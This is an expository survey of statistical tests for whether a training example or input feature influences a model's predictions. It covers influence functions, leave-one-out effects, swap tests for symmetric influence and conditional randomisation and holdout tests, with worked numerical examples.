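# Statistical tests of whether a training example or input feature influences a model's predictions

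## What a test of influence asks

Attribution methods assign a number to each input feature or training example of a machine-learning model. The number should measure the item's influence, which is how much a prediction, or the response that the model predicts, changes when someone alters or removes the item. A hypothesis test compares this number with those that chance alone would produce if the item had no influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the study of influence to work on linear regression, where one outlying observation can pull a fitted line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data.

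### A misclassified sheep

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give a typical modern case, an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a sheep as a dog. To find out why, they used the gradient of the loss. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and its gradient records how it changes as each of the model's parameters changes. They computed how closely the gradient for each training image lined up with the gradient for the sheep photograph. A training image is harmful if the two gradients are strongly opposed, because another training step on that image would raise the loss on the sheep. The two most harmful images showed a dalmatian that looks rather like the sheep, and a dog and a sheep together. A further gradient, taken with respect to the pixels of the training image, put most of the weight on the dog. Yao, Yu and colleagues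 (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, trace predictions in the same way for models that combine images and text, down to phrases and image regions.

The dalmatian explanation may well be right, but a large attribution doesn't establish it, because noise alone can produce one. If 10,000 training images had no influence and their attributions were normally distributed noise, the largest would still be nearly four standard deviations above the average.

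Attribution methods can also produce convincing output from a model that has learned nothing relevant. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The popular method guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the network's output, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps from two other methods for legitimate explanations. Comparing a method's output before and after such shuffling is now a standard check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method needs to pass this check but can still be useless for the task at hand.

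An example's measured influence can also depend on the training run. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. The first of those images received a high attribution when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

Comparison with a control helps. Bacha and George took one training step on only the 10% of a training image's pixels with the highest attributions, and compared it with a step on a random 10%. The high-attribution pixels lowered the test loss by 0.073 more on average (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.116, over 1,000 pairs of images). Yao and colleagues switched off 256 of a model's internal features. This changed 38.3% of the model's answers when they chose the features by influence, and 8.3% when they chose the most active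 ones. These averages over many cases support the methods in general, but they don't show whether the dalmatian in particular influenced the sheep prediction.

Someone who concludes from an attribution that "the model relied on this" is running an informal test with unknown error rates. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) makes the test explicit by describing a user who decides between two sets of possible models, which behave in contrasting ways, using only the attribution.

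### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Suppose someone has enough compute for twenty training runs and wants to find out whether the dalmatian image raises the loss on the sheep. They include the image in ten runs and leave it out of the other ten, using a fresh random seed (the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data) for each run. They then arbitrarily pair each run that includes the image with one that doesn't. In nine of the ten pairs, the run with the dalmatian has the higher loss on the sheep.

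The null hypothesis is the statement that a test is designed to reject, here that removing this image changes nothing beyond chance. If it is true, both losses in a pair come from the same distribution, and either is equally likely to be higher. The test statistic is the number of pairs in which the dalmatian run has the higher loss. Under the null hypothesis, it has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin.

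The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, ten contain exactly nine heads and one contains ten, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. This is not the probability that the image is harmless, which would also depend on how plausible its influence was beforehand.

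A researcher who works at the conventional level of 0.05 calls a result significant, and rejects the null hypothesis, when the p-value is at or below 0.05. With ten pairs that means nine or more, since eight or more heads already has probability 0.055. Two mistakes are possible:

- A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Here its probability is 0.011.
- A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. Its probability depends on how strong the influence really is. If the dalmatian makes the loss higher in 80% of pairs in the long run, nine or more out of ten will turn up only 38% of the time, so the test misses the influence 62% of the time.

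A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Here the power is 0.38. With forty runs instead of twenty, the researcher could reject at fifteen pairs out of twenty, and the power would rise to 0.80. A non-significant result from the smaller experiment would therefore be weak evidence that the dalmatian did no harm.

P-values are calibrated if, under the null hypothesis, they fall below any level *a* with probability at most *a*. For the coin-tossing p-value, this probability is less than *a*. Guaranteeing calibration can make p-values larger than necessary, so that a test rejects less often. *A Model-free Closeness-of-influence Test for Features in Supervised Learning* (Mehrabi and Rossi, 2023) proves that its p-values are calibrated at any sample size, using a general inequality instead of an exact count. With its tolerances set to zero,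 the paper's formula gives a p-value of 0.08 for nine out of ten. The exact calculation gives 0.02, counting extremes in both directions to make the comparison fair. Both p-values are calibrated, but only the exact one would lead to a rejection at 0.05.

Calibration limits the chance of a false finding in a single test, but false findings accumulate over many tests. If a researcher repeated the twenty-run experiment for 10,000 images, none of which had any influence, about 107 would reach nine pairs or more. This is why Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, treat the search for important features as many tests at once and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the findings a procedure reports. They had in mind science and medicine, where a false finding may lead an investigator to pursue a phenomenon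 that doesn't exist.

### Two meanings of "score"

Writers on these tests use the word "score" for two different things. One is a score function, *T(x, y)*, which turns an observation with features *x* and response *y* into a number that a test can compare. The absolute error |*y* − prediction| is a common choice. The analyst can choose another, and in Mehrabi and Rossi's test the choice affects the power but not the type I error guarantee.

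The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed response. The likelihood score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter and shows how to change the parameters to make the observed response more probable. The score follows from the model, so the analyst doesn't choose it.

A small logistic regression shows the difference between the absolute error and the likelihood score. Suppose an observation has features (1, 2) and label 1, and the model has parameters (2, −1). The weighted sum of the features is 2 − 2 = 0, which logistic regression converts into a probability of 0.5 for label 1. The absolute error is a single number, 0.5, while the likelihood score is the error times the features, (0.5, 1). Rao's score test, a classical test of parameter values, is named after the likelihood score.

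### Leaving one example out

The most direct measure of a training example's influence is its leave-one-out effect, the change in a prediction or loss when someone retrains the model without that example. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters fitted to all $n$ training examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those fitted without example $z$, and $L$ for the loss. The effect on a test example is

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

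A positive value means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example was helping. If the dalmatian misled the classifier, its leave-one-out effect on the sheep is negative.

Computing this for every example takes $n + 1$ training runs, which is out of the question for large models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from classical statistics into deep learning. Instead of removing an example, give it a tiny amount of extra weight and work out how the test loss responds:

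$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The formula follows from the fact that the average training loss is at its minimum at the fitted parameters, so its gradient there is zero. Putting extra weight $\varepsilon$ on $z$ adds $\varepsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ to the gradient. To bring the gradient back to zero, the parameters move by approximately $-\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiplying this move by the test gradient gives the approximate change in the test loss.

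The training gradient, on the right, measures how the example pulls on the parameters, and it is large for examples that the model fits badly. (In models trained by maximum likelihood, it is the likelihood score with the sign reversed.) The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse enlarges movements in directions where the loss surface is nearly flat, because the other training examples only weakly constrain the parameters there. The test gradient measures how sensitive the test loss is to the parameters.

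The minus sign makes $\mathcal{I}$ positive when $z$ is harmful, meaning that extra weight on $z$ raises the test loss. Removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal{I}/n$, in which the two minus signs cancel.

Influence functions can underestimate how much removing a training example changes a prediction. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training data, which are 1, 2, 3 and 10. It predicts 4. Without the 10 it predicts 2, a change of −2, but the influence function gives (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) note in *Testing Most Influential Sets* that influence functions systematically underestimate the effect of highly influential points and of groups of points. These cases matter most when looking for influential data.

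Influence functions have a mixed record in neural networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a convolutional network, over the 100 training images with the largest estimates. But the derivation assumes a loss surface with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews later work that found discrepancies between the estimates and the results of actual retraining, and lists the shape of the loss surface, random initialisation and optimisation dynamics among the causes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that the target should be distinguished from the approximation, since influence-function calculations can track some quantity other than the leave-one-out effect. A p-value computed from influence functions may therefore be perfectly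 calibrated for a different quantity from the one the researcher meant to test.

Sometimes the size of an influence seems decisive even without a p-value. Koh and Liang removed 20 children from a set of data on diabetic patients, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a model on the data to predict readmission, and it misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. Koh and Liang knew the right answer because they had planted the fault, but nobody knows the right answer for the dalmatian.

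### What is random?

A leave-one-out effect is a single number, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that its definition assumes deterministic training. A p-value requires a distribution, so something has to vary, and tests of influence differ mainly in what they vary.

The randomness in a test of influence may come from the sample of data. The training set is one draw from a population, and another draw would have contained different examples with different effects. For linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig test the null hypothesis that the largest influence in a dataset reflects natural sampling variation.

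A test of influence may vary the value of one feature given the others. It redraws that feature from the values it could plausibly have taken and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. Burns and colleagues compare a model's original prediction with its predictions after such uninformative replacements.

The randomness in a test of influence may come from the training run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe training as sampling from a distribution of models, so an influential example is one whose removal changes that distribution. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits a retrained model's output into an expected value, which depends on the training data, and training noise, which comes from the random initialisation and data order and averages to zero.

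The answers can differ for the same training point. Consider again a model that predicts the mean, this time of 100 measurements from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Suppose the sample mean is exactly 50 and the largest measurement is 75. Removing that measurement lowers the prediction by 25/99, or about 0.25. Computing a mean involves no randomness, so every retraining gives the same change, and the effect is as significant as possible when compared with training noise. But the effect is not unusual when compared with the variation from sampling the data, because the largest of 100 such measurements reaches 75 or more in about 46% of samples, which gives a p-value of 0.46.

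With neural networks the opposite disagreement can occur, because training noise may hide an effect that is large for the sample. The result of a test can also depend on what varies between training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested leave-one-out effects in a small network for 135,000 pairs of training and test images. The average p-value was 0.331 when the runs differed in their starting parameters, and 0.025 when they shared starting parameters and differed only in how the data were batched.

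Features raise the same difficulty. The data for a house-price model might list the floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet, while the model uses only the entry in square metres. Changing that entry by hand changes the prediction, but redrawing it given the entry in square feet does not, because only one value is possible.

The main approaches differ in what they vary and what they compare:

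- Swap tests exchange the values of two features in part of a random sample and check whether a score function then behaves differently.
- Conditional tests redraw one feature with the others held fixed, or compare it with a knockoff (a synthetic copy that has no effect of its own), to find out whether it carries any further information about the response.
- Slope tests treat a fitted network as an estimate from a random sample and check whether its output really rises or falls with a feature.
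- Tests on a single input replace a patch of an image or a few words of a text with plausible alternatives and compare the predictions.
- Tests for excessive influence compare a training example, or a small set of them, with the most influential examples that ordinary samples contain.
- Retraining tests compare the effect of removing an example with the differences between models trained on the same data.
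- Datamodel tests use randomness that the experimenter supplies, by training many models on random subsets of the data and relating each model's output to the examples in its subset.

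## Comparing scores after two features are swapped

A regression coefficient measures influence only if the regression has the right form. Suppose that two features are independent standard normal variables, and that a response is the square of the first plus some noise and is unrelated to the second. Linear regression on a large sample gives both features coefficients close to zero, even though the response depends on the first.

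To avoid such errors, Mehrabi and Rossi treat influence as a property of the relation between features and response in the population, regardless of what model someone later fits. They assume nothing about the form of that relation, so they have no coefficients to compare. Instead, they compare the distribution of the response before and after swapping the values of two features.

### Symmetric influence

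Take a university that predicts students' first-year grades from their school marks in mathematics and physics, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two marks matter equally, students with 1.2 in mathematics and −0.4 in physics should get the same spread of grades as students with −0.4 in mathematics and 1.2 in physics. Features $i$ and $j$ have symmetric influence on the response if this holds for every combination of values:

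$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_{\text{swap}(i,j)}),$$

where $x_{\text{swap}(i,j)}$ is the feature vector $x$ with entries $i$ and $j$ exchanged. In linear regression this is the familiar idea of equal coefficients. The swap changes the expected response by $(\theta_j - \theta_i)(x_i - x_j)$, which is zero for all values only if $\theta_i = \theta_j$. Mehrabi and Rossi prove the same for logistic regression.

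The definition depends on units, as a comparison of coefficients does. Swapping floor area and number of rooms would turn a house of 120 square metres with four rooms into one of four square metres with 120 rooms. Symmetric influence would then mean that an extra room adds no more to the price than an extra square metre, which is absurd. The definition suits features on a common scale, such as marks, pixel intensities or counts of different microbes.

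Symmetric influence is compatible with any amount of influence. Two irrelevant features have it, and so do two features that matter a great deal and equally. Blais, Weinstein and Yoshida, in *Partially Symmetric Functions are Efficiently Isomorphism-Testable*, used the same term for functions of bits, and set it beside ordinary influence. They define the influence of a set of bits as the probability that the output changes when someone redraws those bits at random, and their symmetric influence as the probability that it changes when someone shuffles them. In a majority vote of three bits, redrawing one bit changes the result with probability 1/4, because the other two must disagree and the new value must differ from the old one. Shuffling the three votes never changes the result. (On their scale, zero means perfect symmetry.)

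Rejecting symmetric influence therefore implies that the response depends on at least one of the two features, since two irrelevant features would be symmetric. It doesn't show which one. Failing to reject leaves open whether either feature matters.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, also compare features with each other, but they use the attributions of a fitted model. Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate these attributions from random samples, so two runs on the same model can rank the features differently. Their tests check, with a bounded error rate, that the highest-ranked features belong at the top. All of the randomness comes from the attribution method, and an analyst can reduce it by drawing more samples. A stable ranking is not evidence that the response in the population depends on the features in that order.

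Exact symmetry is a lot to ask of real data, so Mehrabi and Rossi allow a tolerance $\tau$. Their null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \; \mathbb{E}\left[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(p_{Y|X},\, p_{Y|X_{\text{swap}(i,j)}}\right)\right] \le \tau.$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the response is whether a student passes, this distance is the difference in the probability of passing. Setting $\tau = 0.02$ then allows swaps that change this probability by two percentage points on average. In a linear model with independent standard normal features and noise of standard deviation 1, coefficients 0.1 apart give an expected distance of about 0.045. With $\tau = 0$, the test is for exact symmetric influence.

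### Building the statistic

The test needs $n$ observations and a score function $T$ that the analyst chose without looking at them, for example the absolute error of a model fitted to other data. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the observations into $n/2$ pairs, dropping one if $n$ is odd.
2. In one member of each pair, exchange the values of features $i$ and $j$ and leave the response alone.
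3. Apply $T$ to both members, and record whether the intact one scores at least as high as the altered one.
4. Let $U$ be the share of pairs in which it does.

The two members of a pair are independent draws from the same population, so before the exchange either is equally likely to have the higher score. If the exchange doesn't change the distribution, this remains true, and $U$ should be close to 1/2. Suppose the university's model gives mathematics more weight than physics, and mathematics does matter more. The students whose marks are exchanged then tend to have larger prediction errors than the students they are paired with, and $U$ falls below 1/2.

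The argument for 1/2 depends on the analyst breaking ties at random, as Mehrabi and Rossi note in their proof, but step 3 counts every tie in favour of the intact observation. This is harmless for a continuous score. But suppose $T$ is 1 when a classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the classifier is wrong 10% of the time with or without the exchange. The intact observation then scores lower only when it is right and its partner is wrong, which happens in 9% of pairs. $U$ would be about 0.91 under perfect symmetry, and the test would reject almost every time. Breaking each tie at random avoids this problem.

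### From the share to a p-value

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the intact observation wins. Exchanging the features changes the distribution of the altered observation, and this can't change the probability of any event by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Before the exchange the probability was 1/2, so the distance bounds $|\pi - 1/2|$. It has one part for the response given the features and another for the features themselves:

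$$\left|\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(p_{Y|X},\, p_{Y|X_{\text{swap}(i,j)}}\right)\right] + d_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(p_X,\, p_{X_{\text{swap}(i,j)}}\right).$$

Under the null hypothesis, the expectation is at most $\tau$. The remaining term measures how unusual the altered feature vectors look, regardless of the response, and the analyst must supply an upper bound $\tau_X$ for it. Under the null hypothesis, $\pi$ is therefore within $\tau + \tau_X$ of 1/2.

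This argument holds for any score function $T$, because total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including events defined by $T$. So even an arbitrary or badly fitted score function gives calibrated p-values. But if $T$ doesn't depend on either feature, swapping them never changes a score, and $U$ stays near 1/2 whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

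It remains to allow for chance in $U$ itself. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of $N$ independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expectation by $t$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2Nt^2)$. There are $n/2$ pairs, so

$$P\left(|U - \pi| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp(-nt^2).$$

If the null hypothesis is true, a share that lies $|U - 1/2|$ from one half lies at least $|U - 1/2| - \tau - \tau_X$ from $\pi$. Putting this in place of $t$ gives the p-value

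$$p = 2\exp\left(-n\left(\left|U - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \tau - \tau_X\right)^2\right).$$

The p-value is 1 if the formula gives more than 1, or if $|U - 1/2|$ is no larger than $\tau + \tau_X$. Solving $p \le \alpha$ for $U$ gives the rejection rule

$$\left|U - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \ge \tau + \tau_X + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the university has 1,000 students, which makes 500 pairs, and sets $\tau = 0$. The two marks are the only features and follow a joint normal distribution, so exchanging them leaves their distribution as it was and $\tau_X = 0$. The intact student has the larger error in 220 pairs, so $U = 0.44$ and

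$$p = 2\exp(-1000 \times 0.06^2) = 2e^{-3.6} \approx 0.055.$$

The university can't reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Rejection requires the proportion of pairs to differ from one half by at least $\sqrt{\log(40)/1000} \approx 0.061$, which means 219 pairs or fewer, or 281 or more. With a tolerance of 0.02, a p-value of 0.055 would require 210 pairs rather than 220.

This result does not show that the two marks matter equally. Mehrabi and Rossi suggest using the test to find features that an analyst could merge, for example by replacing two counts of rare microbes with their sum. But the null hypothesis is that the two features are close in importance, so a researcher who merges every pair that the test fails to reject is relying on the test's power to detect differences. In a small sample, the test will fail to reject almost every pair.

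### How conservative the bound is

When $\tau$ and $\tau_X$ are both zero, the exact calculation from the dalmatian experiment applies here, with 500 coin tosses instead of ten. It gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008 for 220 pairs, so the p-value from Hoeffding's inequality is more than six times the exact one. An exact test would reject at 227 pairs or fewer.

A simulation by Mehrabi and Rossi shows the same gap. They drew ten independent standard normal features. The response was the sum of the features' squares plus the square of their sum, with added noise of standard deviation 1. Reordering the features doesn't change this function, so the null hypothesis is true for all 45 pairs of features. The score function was the absolute error of a linear predictor whose coefficients were drawn at random rather than fitted to the data. They tested each pair on 1,000 observations and repeated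 the experiment 1,000 times.

| Nominal level | Average rejection rate over the 45 pairs | Lowest and highest rate for a pair | Exact probability for 500 fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.5% and 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.15 | 2.2% | 1.0% and 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 3.5% | 2.1% and 4.8% | 3.6% |

The test keeps the risk of a false finding within the limit the analyst accepts, even with a useless predictor, but when that limit is 10% the actual risk is only about 1.4%. The simulated rates match the coin calculation, so this gap comes from the inequality rather than the data. The analyst can avoid it by using the binomial distribution directly when $\tau$ and $\tau_X$ are zero. Otherwise, the analyst can use a binomial distribution with success probability $1/2 + \tau + \tau_X$, the worst case that the null hypothesis allows, and double the tail probability to cover deviations in both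 directions.

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) uses exact calculations of this sort for a different question, whether a single feature contributes to a fitted model's accuracy. The test computes the model's loss on each test observation twice, once as usual and once with the feature masked, for example by replacing its value with its average in the training data. The null hypothesis is that the median increase in loss from masking is zero or less, and the statistic is essentially the number of observations for which the loss rises.

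Counting heads allows only certain error rates. With ten tosses, the rate jumps from 0.011 to 0.055 when the cutoff drops from nine heads to eight. Giesecke and colleagues get exactly 0.05 by randomising. Their test always rejects at nine or ten heads, and rejects with probability 0.89 at eight. Two analysts with the same data could then reach different conclusions, so the paper proposes reporting the interval over which the randomised p-value is spread, which is 0.011 to 0.055 for eight heads.

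AICO doesn't require knowing how the features are distributed, because it compares each observation with a masked copy of itself under one fixed model. But its conclusion is only about that model's accuracy, not about the population. Because it tests the median change in loss, it can also miss a feature that matters only for a minority of observations. If a model uses a feature for only a fifth of patients, masking it leaves the loss unchanged for the rest, so the median is zero and the feature isn't significant, however much it matters to that fifth.

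### What the analyst must know about the features

The swap test assumes nothing about how the response depends on the features, but it does need $\tau_X$, and omitting it can make the test invalid. Suppose that the response is unrelated to either feature, and that both features are normal with standard deviation 1, with mean 1 for feature $i$ and mean 0 for feature $j$. Let the score be the value in position $i$. That value is drawn with mean 1 in an intact observation and mean 0 in a swapped one, so the intact observation has the higher score with probability 0.76. With 500 pairs and $\tau_X$ wrongly set to zero, the test would almost certainly reject a true null hypothesis.

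$\tau_X$ is zero when exchanging the two features leaves their joint distribution with all the others unchanged. This is true of independent normal features with the same mean and variance. It is also true of lists of zeros and ones drawn at random with a fixed number of ones, which is the form that random subsets of training examples take, and Mehrabi and Rossi use this to apply their test to the CIFAR-10 image collection. For normal features in general, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they derive the bound

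$$\tau_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}\left(P\Sigma^{-1}P\Sigma - I\right) + (\mu - P\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - P\mu)\right]^{1/2},$$

where $P$ is the matrix that exchanges entries $i$ and $j$. The trace grows as the variances and covariances of the two features diverge, and the other term grows with the difference between their means.

Even a small asymmetry between the two features can make the bound too large for the test to be useful. If two independent features of variance 1 have means 0.1 apart, the formula gives a bound of 0.07, which is more than the allowance for chance in the university example. If their means are one standard deviation apart, the bound is 0.71. Since $U$ can't be more than 0.5 from one half, the test could then never reject, however large the dataset. A tighter formula wouldn't help, because the true distance in that case is 0.52, which is still too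 large. Standardising removes differences in mean and variance but not in correlation. For two standardised features that are uncorrelated with each other but have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with a third, the bound is 0.17.

Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, offer a way around $\tau_X$ for an analyst who knows more. They test whether the distribution of a response given the features stays the same under a group of transformations, such as all rotations. Exchanging two features, together with leaving them alone, forms a group of two. They prove that if the features' own distribution has the symmetry, then testing the conditional distribution is equivalent to testing the features and response jointly. For a swap, the analyst can toss a fair coin for every observation, exchange the two features if it lands heads, and recompute a statistic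 on the whole sample. After $B$ repetitions the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{repetitions with a statistic at least as large as the original}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 99 repetitions and no ties, this test rejects a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level exactly 5% of the time. It also uses all $n$ observations without pairing them.

If the features aren't symmetric, the analyst has to bias the coin to match the probability of each arrangement. In the example with means 1 and 0, an observation that contains the values 2 and 0 has the 2 in feature $i$ with probability 0.88, so the coin should produce that arrangement 88% of the time. The test then needs no allowance for $\tau_X$, but the analyst needs the actual probabilities, not just an upper bound on a distance. If these probabilities are estimated, Chiu and colleagues can guarantee the error rate only in the limit of large samples.

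Some such knowledge seems to be necessary. Chiu and colleagues show that symmetry of this kind amounts to a conditional independence. For a swap, this means that once the two values and all the other features are known, the response does not depend on which value belongs to which feature. They cite a theorem by Shah and Peters (2020) that if a test of such a hypothesis controls type I errors for every distribution satisfying the hypothesis, it has no power against any alternative. With continuous features, no two students have exactly the same two marks in opposite subjects, so the data never contain the direct comparison that the hypothesis is about.

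Mehrabi and Rossi acknowledge this and point to settings where the knowledge exists. Unlabelled data may be plentiful, so an analyst can study the features closely even when responses are scarce. In other cases the experimenter controls the features, as when geneticists choose which genes to disable.

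## Testing a feature while holding the others fixed

Rejecting symmetric influence shows that at least one of two features matters, but not which one. To test a single feature, an analyst has to separate its contribution from the information already in the other features. Suppose first-year grades equal the mathematics mark plus unrelated noise, and physics and mathematics marks have a correlation of 0.6. Physics marks alone then predict grades moderately well, but among students with the same mathematics mark, those with higher physics marks don't get higher grades on average.

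On one widely used definition, physics doesn't matter here, because a feature matters only if it adds information about the response once the others are known. The null hypothesis for feature $j$ is then conditional independence:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p(y \mid x_j, x_{-j}) = p(y \mid x_{-j}),$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) argues for testing this hypothesis instead of the simpler one that the feature and the response are unrelated. The simpler hypothesis is false for physics marks, so a good test would report them as a finding. It can also be true of a feature that matters. For example, if the response is 1 only when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps to predict the response, but together they determine it.

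When two features are redundant, such as the two entries for floor area in the house-price data, the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true for each one, even though dropping both would make the predictions much worse.

In logistic regression and similar models, the null hypothesis is equivalent to the feature's coefficient being zero, as long as no feature can be computed from the others. Regression software prints p-values for this hypothesis, but they can be badly wrong when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features, 10,000 times in each of three settings. For a feature with no effect, the p-value fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations. The problem persisted with 5,000 observations and 2,000 features.

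### Redrawing the feature

The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues needs no model of how the response depends on the features. Instead, the analyst must know how the tested feature is distributed given the others. The test has four steps:

1. Compute a statistic that measures the feature's importance, such as the size of its coefficient in a fitted model.
2. For every observation, redraw the feature from its distribution given that observation's other features, without using the response.
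3. Recompute the statistic on the altered data, refitting the model if the statistic depends on one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ redraws, and compute the p-value as in the coin-tossing test of Chiu and colleagues: one plus the number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the original, divided by $B + 1$.

Suppose the university has data on 300 students and wants to test the physics mark. Both marks are standardised and jointly normal with correlation 0.6, so the physics mark of a student with mathematics mark $m$ has a normal distribution with mean $0.6m$ and standard deviation 0.8. For example, a student with 1.2 in mathematics gets a new physics mark from a normal distribution with mean 0.72. The statistic is the absolute value of the physics coefficient in a regression of grades on both marks, which is 0.18 in the real data. The university redraws the whole column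 of physics marks $B = 999$ times and repeats the regression each time. If 11 of these regressions give a statistic of at least 0.18, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, when no redraw gives a statistic that large.

Under the null hypothesis, the real physics marks are one more draw from the distribution in step 2, even after conditioning on the grades. The original statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the p-value is calibrated. As in the swap test, a poor choice of statistic reduces the power but doesn't affect the calibration.

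Shuffling the physics marks among the students would be easier, but it breaks their link with mathematics as well as any link with grades. Suppose that physics adds nothing, the noise in the grades has standard deviation 1, and the statistic is the correlation between physics marks and grades. The real and redrawn marks both have a correlation of about 0.42 with grades, because they follow mathematics in the same way. Shuffled marks have a correlation near zero. If the university compared 0.42 with zero, it would reject a true null hypothesis almost every time.

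Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, study which statistics give the most power. The redraws keep the response and the other features fixed, so the null hypothesis completely specifies the distribution of the tested column. By classical theory, the best statistic against any particular alternative is then the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under the alternative and under the null hypothesis. The true alternative is unknown in practice, but Katsevich and Ramdas find evidence in favour of statistics that use an estimated likelihood.

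### Fitting the model only once

Refitting a model for every redraw takes a lot of computation, especially with many features. A common way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $m$ features and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $qk/m$, where $q$ is the target rate. It then selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. With 600 features and a target of 10%, if only one feature is selected, its p-value must be at most 0.1/600. Reaching a p-value that small takes at least 5,999 redraws per feature, or about 3.6 million refits in all. In a simulation study by Candès and colleagues with 600 features and 400 observations, the test took about three years of computing time even with shortcuts.

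*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) avoids the refits by fitting one model to training data and using its loss on held-out data as the statistic. The analyst repeatedly redraws the tested feature in the held-out data only and runs the same model on each altered dataset. The analyst computes the p-value by counting the redraws whose loss is no higher than the original. If the feature carries information that the model uses, most redraws will make the predictions worse. Burns and colleagues redraw features in a similar way to test a single prediction.

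The holdout test is a special case of the conditional randomisation test, so its p-values are calibrated even for a model that predicts badly, provided that the redraws come from the right distribution. If the model ignores the feature, the loss is the same on every redraw and the p-value is 1. The test supports a conclusion about the population, unlike AICO, the masking test of Giesecke and colleagues. A badly fitted model may rely on a feature that adds no information beyond the other features. A correct explanation of that model should list the feature as important, but the holdout test will still reject for that feature no more often than its error rate allows.

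Tansey and colleagues tried the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 observations and 500 features. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, and only 40 features affected the response, some of them nonlinearly. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%. When they shuffled each feature instead of redrawing it given the others, the actual rate was nearly 80%. Redrawing from an estimated distribution gave a much lower rate, but it was still above 10%. They then estimated the distribution 100 times on resampled data and used the spread of the estimates to weight the redraws conservatively. This brought the rate close to 10%.

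Holding out data for testing reduces power. A cross-validated version trains five models and uses each to predict the fifth of the data it wasn't trained on. With lasso regression, which shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero, this version found 45% of the relevant features on average, compared with 15% for a knockoff procedure that also used the lasso. Nobody had proved that the cross-validated p-values are calibrated, because the five models share training data, but in the simulations the p-values were calibrated or conservative. Random forests had little power, probably because a small change to a feature often leaves their predictions unchanged.

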